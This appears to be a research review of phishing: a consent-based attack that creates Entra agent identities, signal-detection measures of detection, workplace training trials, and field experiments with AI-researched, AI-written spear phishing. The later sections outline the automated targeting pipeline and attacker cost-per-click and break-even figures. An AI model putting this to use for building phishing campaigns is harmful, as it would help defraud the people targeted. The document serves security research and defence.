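Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, describes an attacker who prepares a blueprint and sends an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft permission page. If the employee approves, Entra lets the blueprint create agent identities inside the organisation. The attacker also needs some details about the organisation and an employee responsible for the agent, which Proofpoint found were available without a break-in. The attacker can then create up to 250 identities and obtain a token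 for them. The attack doesn't require a working AI model, because the attacker only wants the accounts.

The attacker's access depends on who consented. An ordinary employee can pass on only their own access, while an administrator can approve permissions for the whole organisation. In Proofpoint's experiment, the new agents could read information about users and groups. Some inherited permissions were not visible in Microsoft's management tools, which would make it harder for a security team to find out what an agent could do. The team could control the original consent but could not separately withdraw the blueprint's right to create agents.

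The attack would succeed if just one administrator approved the request. If an organisation had five administrators and each had a 1% chance of approving, the chance that at least one would approve would be nearly 5%, again assuming that their decisions were independent. Their decisions may well not be independent, since a colleague's approval can make the request look legitimate and a colleague's warning can stop others from approving it.

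Proofpoint told Microsoft about the technique before publishing it. Antipov reported that there was no evidence of real attacks, and eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) described a demonstration by researchers, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, suggested that criminals were already using it. More organisations could be exposed from November 2026, when Microsoft planned to start letting ordinary Entra users create blueprints by default.

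The experiment showed what an attacker could do after someone approved an agent, but it did not measure how many employees would approve one. People may do so as readily as they approve a calendar app, because the two requests follow the same familiar pattern, or they may hesitate because few of them have approved an agent before. That hesitation would probably fade if employers began asking staff to approve new agents every week.

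## Who clicks on phishing, and what training changes

Skill at spotting phishing depends on two rates: the share of phishing a person flags as suspicious, and the share of genuine mail they wrongly flag. A click rate doesn't measure the second, so someone who deleted all their mail would have a perfect score. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use for tasks such as finding tumours on X-rays, turns the two rates into separate measures of ability and caution.

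### Measuring ability and caution

The theory assumes that every email gives the reader some impression of suspiciousness. Phishing gives a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds of mail overlap. The reader flags any email that exceeds a personal threshold. If H is the share of phishing flagged and F is the share of genuine mail flagged, then:

- Ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

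The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell phishing from genuine mail. A higher c means the reader is less willing to call a message suspicious.

Someone who flags 80% of phishing and 10% of genuine mail has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and a c of −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. If phishing becomes rare and her threshold, c, drifts up to 1.0 while her ability, d′, stays the same, then z(H) = d′/2 − c = 0.06. She now catches only about 52% of phishing and flags only 2% of genuine mail.

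This drift can be sensible, because when phishing is rare nearly all false alarms come from the huge number of genuine emails. The threshold with the lowest total cost satisfies

d′ × c = ln(genuine emails per phishing email ÷ relative cost of a miss)

where the relative cost is how many times worse it is to miss a phishing email than to flag a genuine one. The table applies this to 1,000 emails, 10 of them phishing, for a reader with a d′ of 2.12.

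| Threshold c | Phishing caught, out of 10 | Genuine mail flagged, out of 990 | Relative cost at which this threshold is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 8.0 | 99 | 62 |
| 1.00 | 5.2 | 19 | 12 |
| 2.16 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Someone who considers missing a phishing email and needlessly checking a legitimate one equally bad should therefore let most phishing through. For an employer, one stolen password may be worse than thousands of needless checks, so employers may want employees to check emails at a much lower level of suspicion than the employees would choose themselves.

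### What happens when phishing is rare

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, used a simulated clerical job to test how the rarity of email attacks affects people's ability to catch them. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because filters that remove most attacks make people worse at catching the rest.

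The experiment had only 33 participants, all of them students, according to Kaspersky, a security company. If they were split evenly, the condition where attacks were rarest had about 11 people, who saw three attacks each. Accuracy alone also cannot show whether people needed more evidence before calling an email an attack or lost some ability to tell attacks from legitimate emails.

Even if the effect is as strong as it appears, filtering still helps. If a filter cuts the attacks in 300 emails from 60 to 3, at most 3 can succeed, whereas a person who missed only 10% of the original 60 would let in 6.

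Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, ran two online experiments in which participants judged whether emails were phishing or chose what to do with them. They measured participants' ability to detect phishing separately from their threshold for treating an email as phishing. Participants behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to detect phishing left them vulnerable. They were less willing to treat emails as legitimate if they expected worse consequences, and more willing if they were more confident.

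The researchers also varied whether they told participants how common phishing would be, and the main patterns held either way. This does not contradict Sawyer and Hancock, because half of the emails were phishing, so participants did not read long stretches of harmless mail before an attack arrived.

Scores on such tests may be a poor guide to people's safety at home. In *Challenges in Using Data Logs to Validate Phishing Detection Ability Metrics*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) repeated the task with 98 people who had agreed to run monitoring software on their own computers. These participants performed about as well as the earlier sample, but their scores did not predict whether their computers had encountered malicious files or websites. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

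People seem to differ more in caution than in their ability to detect phishing. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, a 2026 eye-tracking study, participants had similar d′ values, which measure this ability, but their thresholds for suspicion varied widely. This may help explain why Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, concluded that changing people's thresholds would bring a greater net benefit than improving their ability.

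Advice to look for warning signs may change how readily people call an email phishing without making them much better at telling phishing from genuine email. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) tested people on emails with different numbers of typical phishing features. Each extra feature multiplied the odds of mistaking a genuine email for phishing by about 1.46. The coefficients of the paper's statistical model imply that it multiplied the odds of catching a phishing email by the same factor. People who rely on these features would be more likely to miss a phishing email that lacks them.

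*Many phish in the 𝒞* also objects that the theory usually assigns each person one fixed way of deciding, although the same person may deliberate over one email and react emotionally to the next. A single d′ also does not separate the effects of different kinds of persuasion.

### What predicts clicking

The content of a phishing email often matters more than who receives it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent hospital staff in California ten simulated phishing emails, which are harmless imitations that employers use as tests. The share of delivered messages that led to a click ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about a change to the vacation policy. An email about enrolling for benefits reached only 7.6%, despite its similar theme to the vacation email.

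NIST's Phish Scale rates how hard phishing emails are to detect, based on how many visible clues they contain and how well their story fits the recipient's work. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) applied the scale to 19 emails at a US financial technology company. Recipients clicked on 7.0% of the easy messages delivered, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The hard emails had both fewer clues and a better fit, so the result does not show which mattered more.

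Workplaces also differ widely. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed over 68,000 delivered emails at 36 organizations and found significant differences, including between economic sectors. A click rate from one hospital or bank is therefore a poor benchmark for another employer.

The type of work people do also predicts clicking. *Phishing in Organizations*, by Daniele Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich, grouped employees of a large Swiss company by how they used computers at work. People who used one specialized program all day, such as shop staff at a till, clicked more than office workers or people who rarely used a computer. Office workers and people who rarely used a computer did not differ significantly, so more computer use did not in itself protect people. After accounting for type of job, the researchers found no overall difference between men and women, contrary to several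 earlier studies.

Studies disagree on how age affects susceptibility to phishing. In the Swiss company, employees aged 18 and 19 were by far the most likely to click. Those aged 50 to 59 were also more at risk than people in their twenties, but employees over 60 were among the best performers. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* found greater vulnerability in older people with lower cognitive ability and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. People still working after 60 are probably healthier and sharper than average for their age, which could explain much of the disagreement.

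Reasoning ability may matter at younger ages as well. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants judged 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails, and scores on a test of analogies were among the best predictors of accuracy. The evidence that length of service matters is weaker. Lain and colleagues cite earlier research linking seniority at an organization to lower susceptibility, but seniority can mean rank as well as time since joining.

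A heavy workload makes phishing harder to spot. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which multitasking and a high memory load severely impaired detection. Similarly, memorizing a code tripled people's errors with browser warnings in the experiment by Jenkins and colleagues. But *Understanding security behavior of real users* reports that multitasking and incentives had complex effects on performance.

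### Is repeated clicking a habit?

Some people click on phishing messages repeatedly. Hydari and colleagues studied logs of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of delivered messages. Those who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked.

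This gap could mean that clicking forms a habit, or simply that some people are always more likely to click. The researchers tried several ways of separating the two, and the answers varied remarkably:

| Method | Estimated effect of one click on the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Compare each person with their own average | −8.8 percentage points |
| No adjustment for stable differences or past behaviour | +11.6 points |
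| Adjust for stable differences between people | +1.4 points |
| Adjust for stable differences and past behaviour | +7.1 points |

The first method's negative number is a statistical artefact, though it would make a training programme look successful. Someone who clicks on exactly one of ten emails cannot have clicked on the next one, so a click appears to protect them even if nothing has changed. Hydari and colleagues think the true effect lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points. If it is 1.4, stable differences between people would explain 85–90% of the apparent habit.

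An employer could use this finding to give extra protection to people who click often, but protecting only them would leave out most of the people an attacker could eventually fool. In the hospital trial, 56% of staff clicked at least once in eight months, while only 9.8% clicked three or more times.

### Three large trials of training

Many employers use embedded training, in which anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email sees a page that explains the mistake. Lain et al. and Ho et al. each tested this training by randomly assigning some employees not to see the page. Rozema and Davis tested mandatory lessons that employees took before receiving one simulated phishing email.

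| Trial | Participants | Duration | Click rate without training | Click rate with training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, Swiss company | 14,733 | 15 months, 8 emails each | 5.2% of messages sent | 6.1% | +0.9 points |
| Ho and colleagues, California hospital system | 19,789 | 8 months, 1 email a month | 13.8% of messages delivered | 12.0% | −1.7 points |
| Rozema and Davis, US financial technology company | 12,511 | About 5 months, 1 email each | 9.8% of messages delivered | 10.5% | +0.7 points |

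The Swiss rates come from 3,593 clicks in the trained half of the sample and 3,087 in the untrained half. The hospital rates are simple averages over the ten emails.

The Swiss result was the most surprising because the training page followed recommended practice, but people assigned to it did worse. They also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password. In the group with training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. This comparison is particularly relevant because the page could only affect people who had already clicked once.

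A false sense of security may be the reason. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% said that seeing it made them feel safe and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire, and not all of them had seen the page. The training was voluntary, so the trial did not test pages that people have to read.

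Ho and colleagues found that training had a small benefit, reducing the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% interval 5% to 14%). They compared four kinds of training page (static or interactive, and general or adapted to the email the person had clicked on), and none was consistently best.

The 1.7-point gap may understate the effect on people who saw a training page. Only 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, so few people in the training groups had received any training by the second month. If about 30% had seen a page at a typical point in the trial, and only they benefited, their click rate would have fallen by five to six points. The hospital's overall gain would still be only 1.7 points, because this method trains people only after they click.

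More than half of the training sessions shown to people who clicked lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of all sessions. Among people assigned interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on phishing again. Among those assigned static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds. Neither result proves that the training caused the difference, because people chose whether to finish, and only those who clicked repeatedly could complete several sessions.

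The hospital's annual security course had no measurable benefit either. Staff who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison was not randomized, but completion dates depended largely on when people were hired, so it is more informative than comparing volunteers with people who avoided the course.

Rozema and Davis say their result confirms that training does not work, but their untrained group had only 462 people. A simple calculation gives a 95% interval for training's effect on the click rate that runs from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a rise of 3.5. The trial therefore cannot rule out a benefit as large as the hospital's.

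The paper's results for difficult emails also deserve more attention than it gives them. It reports no significant link between the effect of training and how hard the email was, although the p-value was 0.014. The effect was 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones. This could be a chance finding, because only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard email if the mix of emails was the same in every group, but it would matter a lot if another trial confirmed it.

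### Studies that find a benefit

Early laboratory studies found larger gains from training. Ho and colleagues note that volunteers in such studies often spent several minutes on the material (15 minutes in one case), while hospital staff usually closed the page within seconds. Training may teach people something when they pay attention but still achieve little at work.

Several workplace studies also report improvement. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) found that employees clicked less in later phases of a long series of simulations. Hillman, Harel and Toch, in *Evaluating organizational phishing awareness training on an enterprise scale*, sent three simulated emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution, and failure rates fell over time. They call their study a controlled experiment, but Ho and colleagues object that it had no true control group. Without one, failure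 rates may have fallen only because later emails were less convincing.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) sought a clearer baseline by sending its first simulated phishing emails before any mandatory training. It then sent more than 13,000 over a year. Nobody received the same email twice, so people couldn't recognize an old test, but each person's earlier and later results came from different emails. In the hospital trial, switching emails could change the click rate by nearly 30 percentage points, far more than any plausible effect of training.

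Ho and colleagues also review a study of 19,000 employees, in which Siadati and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for differences between emails and concluded that training helped people recognize persuasive phishing. This is better evidence than a simple comparison over time, although employees were not randomly assigned to training. In a randomized trial, however, Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference after three rounds of simulations.

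In a later, smaller study by Lain's team, training reduced failures slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing future tests. The benefit may therefore come mainly from reminding people that phishing exists. This fits Wash's finding that experts notice the same oddities as everyone else but more readily think of phishing as the explanation.

The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from the university logs. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by a basic training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when the page discussed emotions or mental shortcuts, and it disappeared when the page also urged people to report phishing. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made matters slightly worse.

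These comparisons are less certain than their small error margins suggest. They rest on only 17 emails, each with its own training page, and the helpful features appeared mostly in the later campaigns. Everyone who clicked was directed to a training page, so we cannot tell from the logs what would have happened with no training. Even the best pages only cancelled the apparent harm of an earlier click.

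### Why reports may matter more than clicks

A small change in the click rate makes little difference to an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose 20 employees receive the same email and decide independently whether to click. At the hospital's average rates, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 95% without training and 92% with it. An employee who reports the email can protect everyone who has not yet opened it, because the security team can remove it from their inboxes.

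Employees' reports would usually reveal a phishing campaign quickly. After the Swiss company added a reporting button to its email program, about 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, probably at least one of them within five minutes.

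The first report may still come too late to protect the first person who clicks. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 emails that were both clicked and reported, and a report came first in 9 cases. In those cases, the report typically came only about half an hour before the first click, so the security team would have to act quickly or automatically. If a spear-phishing email goes to only one person, no colleague can report it first.

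In the Swiss company, the employees most likely to click on simulated phishing emails were those who used one specialized program. They reported 7.6% of the emails, compared with 22% for office workers. A department made up mainly of such employees, such as shop staff, would therefore have more victims and fewer people to warn the rest.

False reports add work, but the company could handle it. Employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam. Software sorted most of them, leaving about 1.5 a day for staff to examine. An organization with good sorting software can encourage people to report emails on weaker suspicion, since a false report does much less harm than ignoring a genuine email.

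Training has not clearly increased the reporting of phishing. In the conference poster *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis said that interactive training raised reporting by 37% compared with no training, among about 4,000 participants. In their larger analysis, the reporting rate was 9.9% with training and 8.9% without, a relative increase of 11% that was not statistically significant.

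Thanking people for correct reports may work better. In the Swiss company, employees who learned that they had correctly reported phishing went on to report more than a comparison group. But part of the difference may reflect who was in each group, because everyone who got this feedback had made at least one correct report, while the comparison group included people who had reported only genuine mail.

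### What simulations do to attention

The trials found little sign that simulated phishing wears people out at the rates they used, even though every test takes time and gives people one more message to distrust. Swiss employees kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months. In the hospital, people completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones. Growing fatigue should have lowered the second figure, but completion was so low from the start that it had little room to fall.

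Phishing exercises have other drawbacks that are harder to measure. Some employees said in interviews that they welcomed the exercises, but Ho and colleagues also cite research that found stress, lower confidence and fatigue from too many security reminders. The Swiss company had to cancel a simulated phishing message made to look like it came from its chief executive because it caused confusion.

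Phishing simulations are too infrequent to do much to counter the effect of rarity, although in principle enough of them could. Someone who receives 50 emails on each of 21 working days gets 1,050 a month, so one simulation a month makes up about 0.1% of their email. Reaching the 5% rate in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment would take more than 50 simulations a month, which would surely use up far more attention than it saved.

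Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on one simulated phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points when the two shared no tricks, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. This is evidence against another worry, that people learn to recognize only the simulations, because they should then have done better when the tricks were repeated. People seem to have lasting weaknesses for particular tricks, and a page shown after one mistake did not remove them.

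Employees can, however, learn to recognize a test by irrelevant features. The Swiss company put warnings on some of its simulated emails but not on other suspicious mail. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that people may have associated the warnings with exercises, which could make the warnings look more effective than they would be in ordinary use.

Employees in the Swiss study also reported real phishing emails. Their 918 reports during the last five months led the researchers to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 messages. The study did not compare how trained and untrained employees handled these emails, so it remains unclear whether the training page made any difference.

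## Phishing written and sent by AI: what the field experiments found

The trials of phishing training sent the same text to hundreds or thousands of employees. Spear phishing can now reach just as many people, because language models can research each target and write an individual email for a few cents. In experiments since 2023, click rates for AI-written phishing have ranged from under 4% to 56%. Much of that variation comes from who took part and how specific the emails were.

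An automated campaign starts with a list of names or email addresses. Software searches the web for each person and collects public pages, such as a staff profile or a social media account. A language model condenses these into a short description of the person's job, interests and recent projects. A model then writes an email that suits the description and appears to come from someone who might plausibly contact them. A biologist whose web page mentions river fish might get an invitation to a workshop on freshwater ecology. Each email has its own link, so the sender can record who clicked.

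The research step works much better when the software starts with more than an email address. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, gave an AI agent each target's affiliation and field of work. The agent usually stopped after two to five web sources, and 88% of its profiles were accurate and sufficiently detailed. The system in Maroni's *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, started with just an email address. In tests, it identified the right name in only 51% of cases and the right LinkedIn profile in 57%.

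### A test on 7,700 university staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be the largest experiment so far on personalized AI phishing, which they ran at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They collected 7,741 staff email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. From this group, they randomly chose 100 people to receive hand-written spear phishing and 600 to receive generic phishing. The other 3,310 got emails that AI had researched and written. The 3,731 people for whom they found no public information could receive only generic phishing.

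A senior security researcher wrote the 100 personal emails by hand, with five minutes to read about each target and two minutes to write. The study also used two generic emails, each sent with the same wording to every recipient. A language model wrote one, an invitation to a survey about communication at the university. The other was a human-written password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier training.

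| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate, messages sent | Click rate, messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalized, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper's headline rates are 10.0%, 24.2%, 3.7% and 4.1%. The paper describes all four as shares of messages delivered, but the first, for personalized AI emails, is a share of messages sent. As a share of messages delivered, it is 10.4%, so the error makes little difference.

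In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, personalization by AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.5. This estimate covers only the people with public information, whom the researchers assigned at random. Of the 547 in this group who received a generic email, 32 (5.9%) clicked. The paper reports a larger factor, 2.74, and concludes that personalization by AI "almost triples" the click rate. That factor matches the rate for all personalized emails, including the hand-written ones, divided by the rate for all generic emails. This comparison is unfair because most people who got generic emails had no public information, and they clicked less than others even when the email was the same.

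Even this smaller effect may not be due to personalization alone. The personalized emails covered many topics, mostly conferences, seminars and research collaborations, while each generic email had a single text. Click rates in the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues varied widely between emails, so a better-chosen generic text might have worked as well as the personalized emails.

The setting probably kept all the click rates down. The university announced the exercise a week before the first phishing emails and told staff to delete anything suspicious. It also runs regular phishing training. Because of its privacy rules, the researchers used small language models on their own hardware instead of stronger commercial ones. Czybik and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound.

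They also report that the university's commercial mail filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when tested on the attack. During the campaign itself, the university exempted the sending server from filtering, so the click rates come from unfiltered emails. The links led to a harmless training page, so the filter also had no malicious website to detect. Still, the result shows how little a filter can detect from the wording of a well-written email. Czybik and colleagues note that the campaign reused its sender names, which would have been a reliable signal once someone noticed the pattern.

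### Does AI writing help without personalization?

In the Braunschweig experiment, the generic AI email did no better than the generic human one. Among all recipients, 3.7% clicked on the AI email and 4.1% on the human one. Among those with public information about them, the AI email did slightly better, with 18 clicks from 264 delivered emails compared with 14 from 283. Neither difference is statistically significant.

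Czybik and colleagues also review three large trials of AI-written phishing that did not adapt the text to each recipient:

- Weinz and colleagues studied 36,699 people in several organizations. Click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly in smaller companies, and AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones.
- Bethany and colleagues studied 9,129 people at a university and found that AI could match human writers at lateral phishing, in which the email appears to come from inside the organization.
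- Sniegowski's master's thesis, with 23,743 participants, found that text from specially trained models often seemed more credible because it was polished and suited its context.

These results suggest that AI can write an ordinary phishing email about as well as a person can. This is most useful to attackers who write badly in the target's language. An attacker who writes well gains little, because he can already send one good email to a million people.

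### What public information adds

Czybik and colleagues found that people with more information online were harder to deceive. They divided the targets into three groups by the length of the profile that the AI had written about them. The table compares click rates on delivered emails, with the two generic emails combined.

| Length of profile | Personalized AI emails | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|
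| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Personalization about doubled the click rate for people with short or medium profiles but made hardly any difference for those with long ones. People with long profiles do not seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as the others, although there were only ten such clicks.

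The researchers think the model handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing the facts and drifting away from the person's interests. Their measurements only weakly support this explanation. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for shorter ones, but 17% of a long profile can easily be more words than 18% of a short one. Emails based on long profiles strayed from the person's main topics slightly more often.

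Another possible explanation is that some recipients recognized the type of email. University staff with long web profiles are often senior academics, who get many unwanted invitations to conferences and collaborations, and the AI wrote many emails of this kind. That experience would not have helped them spot a fake password reset or staff survey.

The accuracy of the details in a phishing email seems to matter more than their number. In Maroni's experiment, 8 of 28 students clicked on a personalized AI email, compared with 1 of 27 who received a generic one. The personalized email had a relevant topic for 14 of the 28 students, and 7 of them clicked, compared with 1 of the other 14. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked, but that would happen by chance about 16% of the time even if names made no difference. Two students wrote back to correct mistakes about their name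 or interests.

That experiment's comparison of personalized and generic emails is less reliable than its comparison of topics. The students who got personalized emails had volunteered through a form, while the university's IT department supplied the addresses for the generic group. The generic emails also went out about three weeks later.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of detail more directly, in a survey of 180 US workers. A model wrote phishing emails with four levels of information. The first used only the person's workplace, the second added name and job title, the third added responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the average convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100. It also raised the odds that people said they would open the link by 28%, so the odds about doubled from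 the first level to the fourth. Participants said that wrong or vague details, or a request through an unusual channel, made them suspicious.

These participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so their answers are weak evidence of how many people would click in a real inbox. The survey also found that as personalized emails became more detailed, people who did not intend to click became less likely to choose reporting and more likely to choose deletion. If people behave this way at work, security teams will get fewer early warnings about the most convincing emails. Each report will also help less if every recipient gets a different text, because the team cannot find the other emails by searching for the same words.

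Attackers need little information to personalize a phishing email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), five language models wrote almost 18,000 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The amount of new information per post fell quickly, and the researchers concluded that 10 to 15 posts are enough. An email typically used only one or two real facts about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented the rest. Each email cost less than one cent to write.

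Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had 70 people rate the suspiciousness of either a selection of the AI emails or real phishing emails from an industry database. They did not send the AI emails to the people described in them. The AI emails scored 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness, and the real phishing emails scored 4.44. The group that rated the AI emails found them slightly less suspicious than genuine messages, which scored 3.11. But the genuine messages were old business emails from the energy company Enron, which may look odd to a stranger out of context. The raters also could not tell whether the personal details in the AI emails were true, while a real target would notice errors such as a hobby they had never had.

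Removing personal information from the web may therefore protect people less than they might expect. Deleting half of a long profile still leaves enough for a plausible email, and the people in Braunschweig with short profiles clicked most. Attackers couldn't personalize emails this way if they found no information about a person, but universities and public bodies usually have to publish staff names and roles.

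### Can AI match a human expert?

In Braunschweig, the human writer did better than the AI by 14 percentage points (95% interval about 5 to 22), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Both had access to the same kind of public information and used the same invented senders. But the result depends on the skill of one specialist and on AI models that were small even when the researchers chose them.

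Heiding and colleagues reached a different result with stronger models from 2024. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or charity donation. Participants stated their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would record their clicks.

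The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The control group got a lightly edited spam message about a research workshop. The second group got an email written by human experts that offered a place on a research project with a prominent academic. The third got individual emails that AI had researched and written. The fourth got the same kind of emails, but people could correct the AI's work before it was sent. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

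| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The intervals are wide because the groups were so small. For a click rate of 54% among 26 people, the usual approximation gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.19

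or 19 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two such groups is larger still, at about 28 points. The AI emails were clearly more effective than the control email, but the true rate for AI could be more than 25 points above or below the rate for human experts. To detect a difference of ten points reliably, the researchers would have needed nearly 400 people in each group.

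The human emails in this trial were also a weaker test of what an expert can do, because the experts wrote one text for the whole group, whereas the AI wrote to each person about their own work. By mistake, the link in 11 of the 24 human emails covered the last 25 words as well as the intended phrase. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the correct version. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 24 people, a single detail like this can change the result considerably.

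*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier trial by Heiding's group, found that emails by human experts drew far more clicks than emails by GPT-4. Among 112 participants, between 30% and 44% clicked on the GPT-4 emails, and between 69% and 79% clicked on emails that people had designed with a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts. The later trial suggests that AI's emails became as effective as the experts' within about a year. But the rate for human experts also fell between the two trials, from at least 69% to 54%, and the control rate fell from at least 19% to 12%. The participants or the emails must have differed in ways unrelated to AI.

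### Why 54% and 10% are compatible

The two main experiments found very different click rates for personalized AI phishing, but under different conditions. Heiding's participants had signed up for emails, so they roughly expected a stranger's message about their research, while the Braunschweig staff had just received a warning about phishing. Heiding's participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the AI find the right person. In Braunschweig, the software had only an email address and the first five search results.

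The two experiments also used different models. Heiding's team used GPT-4o for research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing, both among the best available in 2024. The Braunschweig team used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Neither experiment varied the model while keeping everything else the same, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the models rather than the participants.

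An employer estimating how many staff would click should therefore start from the 10%, and perhaps adjust it upwards if staff have had no warning or attackers have better models. The 54% is more useful as evidence that AI can write an email that gets over a third of interested, unsuspecting people to click a link.

### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalized emails, or $0.03 per email. Of that total, $100 was the estimated cost of renting a graphics card for 50 hours. Since 10.0% of the emails sent led to a click, each click cost about $0.30.

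Writing 100 emails by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes, and the emails got 24 clicks, or one for every 29 minutes of work. In their own calculations, Heiding and colleagues use hourly wages of $34.55 for the United States and $2.25 for the world as a whole. At these rates, a click from a hand-written email would cost $16.80 or $1.09. The AI was therefore about 4 to 56 times cheaper per click, although it got fewer than half as many clicks from the same number of people.

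Generic phishing may cost even less per click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that attackers spend about a cent per email on web domains, because spam filters tend to block a domain after around 100 emails. If writing one generic text costs almost nothing, a click from the people with public information in Braunschweig would cost about $0.19. A click from a personalized AI email would cost $0.40 with the same domain cost included. An attacker with unlimited addresses and no particular target would therefore get more clicks for the money from generic emails.

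Personalization pays off when the list of targets is limited, as it is for an attacker who wants to get into one company. Personalizing 1,000 emails would cost an extra $30 and produce about 46 more clicks. That is $0.65 per additional click, which is very little if one click can lead to a break-in.

Most clicks do not lead to a loss, however. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, in campaigns that asked for a password, 3.0% of test emails led someone to enter one, about a quarter of the overall click rate. If the same proportion held in Braunschweig, a stolen password would cost an attacker about $1.25.

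### When automation pays

Heiding and colleagues extended the calculation to an attacker's profit. In simplified form, their model is

profit per email = payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost

The payoff is an industry estimate of $136 per successful fraud. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that bring in money. There are no good data on this rate for phishing, so the researchers used rates from online marketing, which range from 0.6% for property to 7.9% for food and drink. The cost includes $0.05 per email for computing and domains, and one minute of a person's time. The researchers also estimated that building the system takes 260 hours and costs $16,120.

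Their break-even points assume that 54% of people click. The last column repeats the calculation with the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, leaving everything else the same.

| Conversion rate | Targets needed to break even, 54% click rate | Targets needed to break even, 10% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | About 16,300 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | About 69,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Never |

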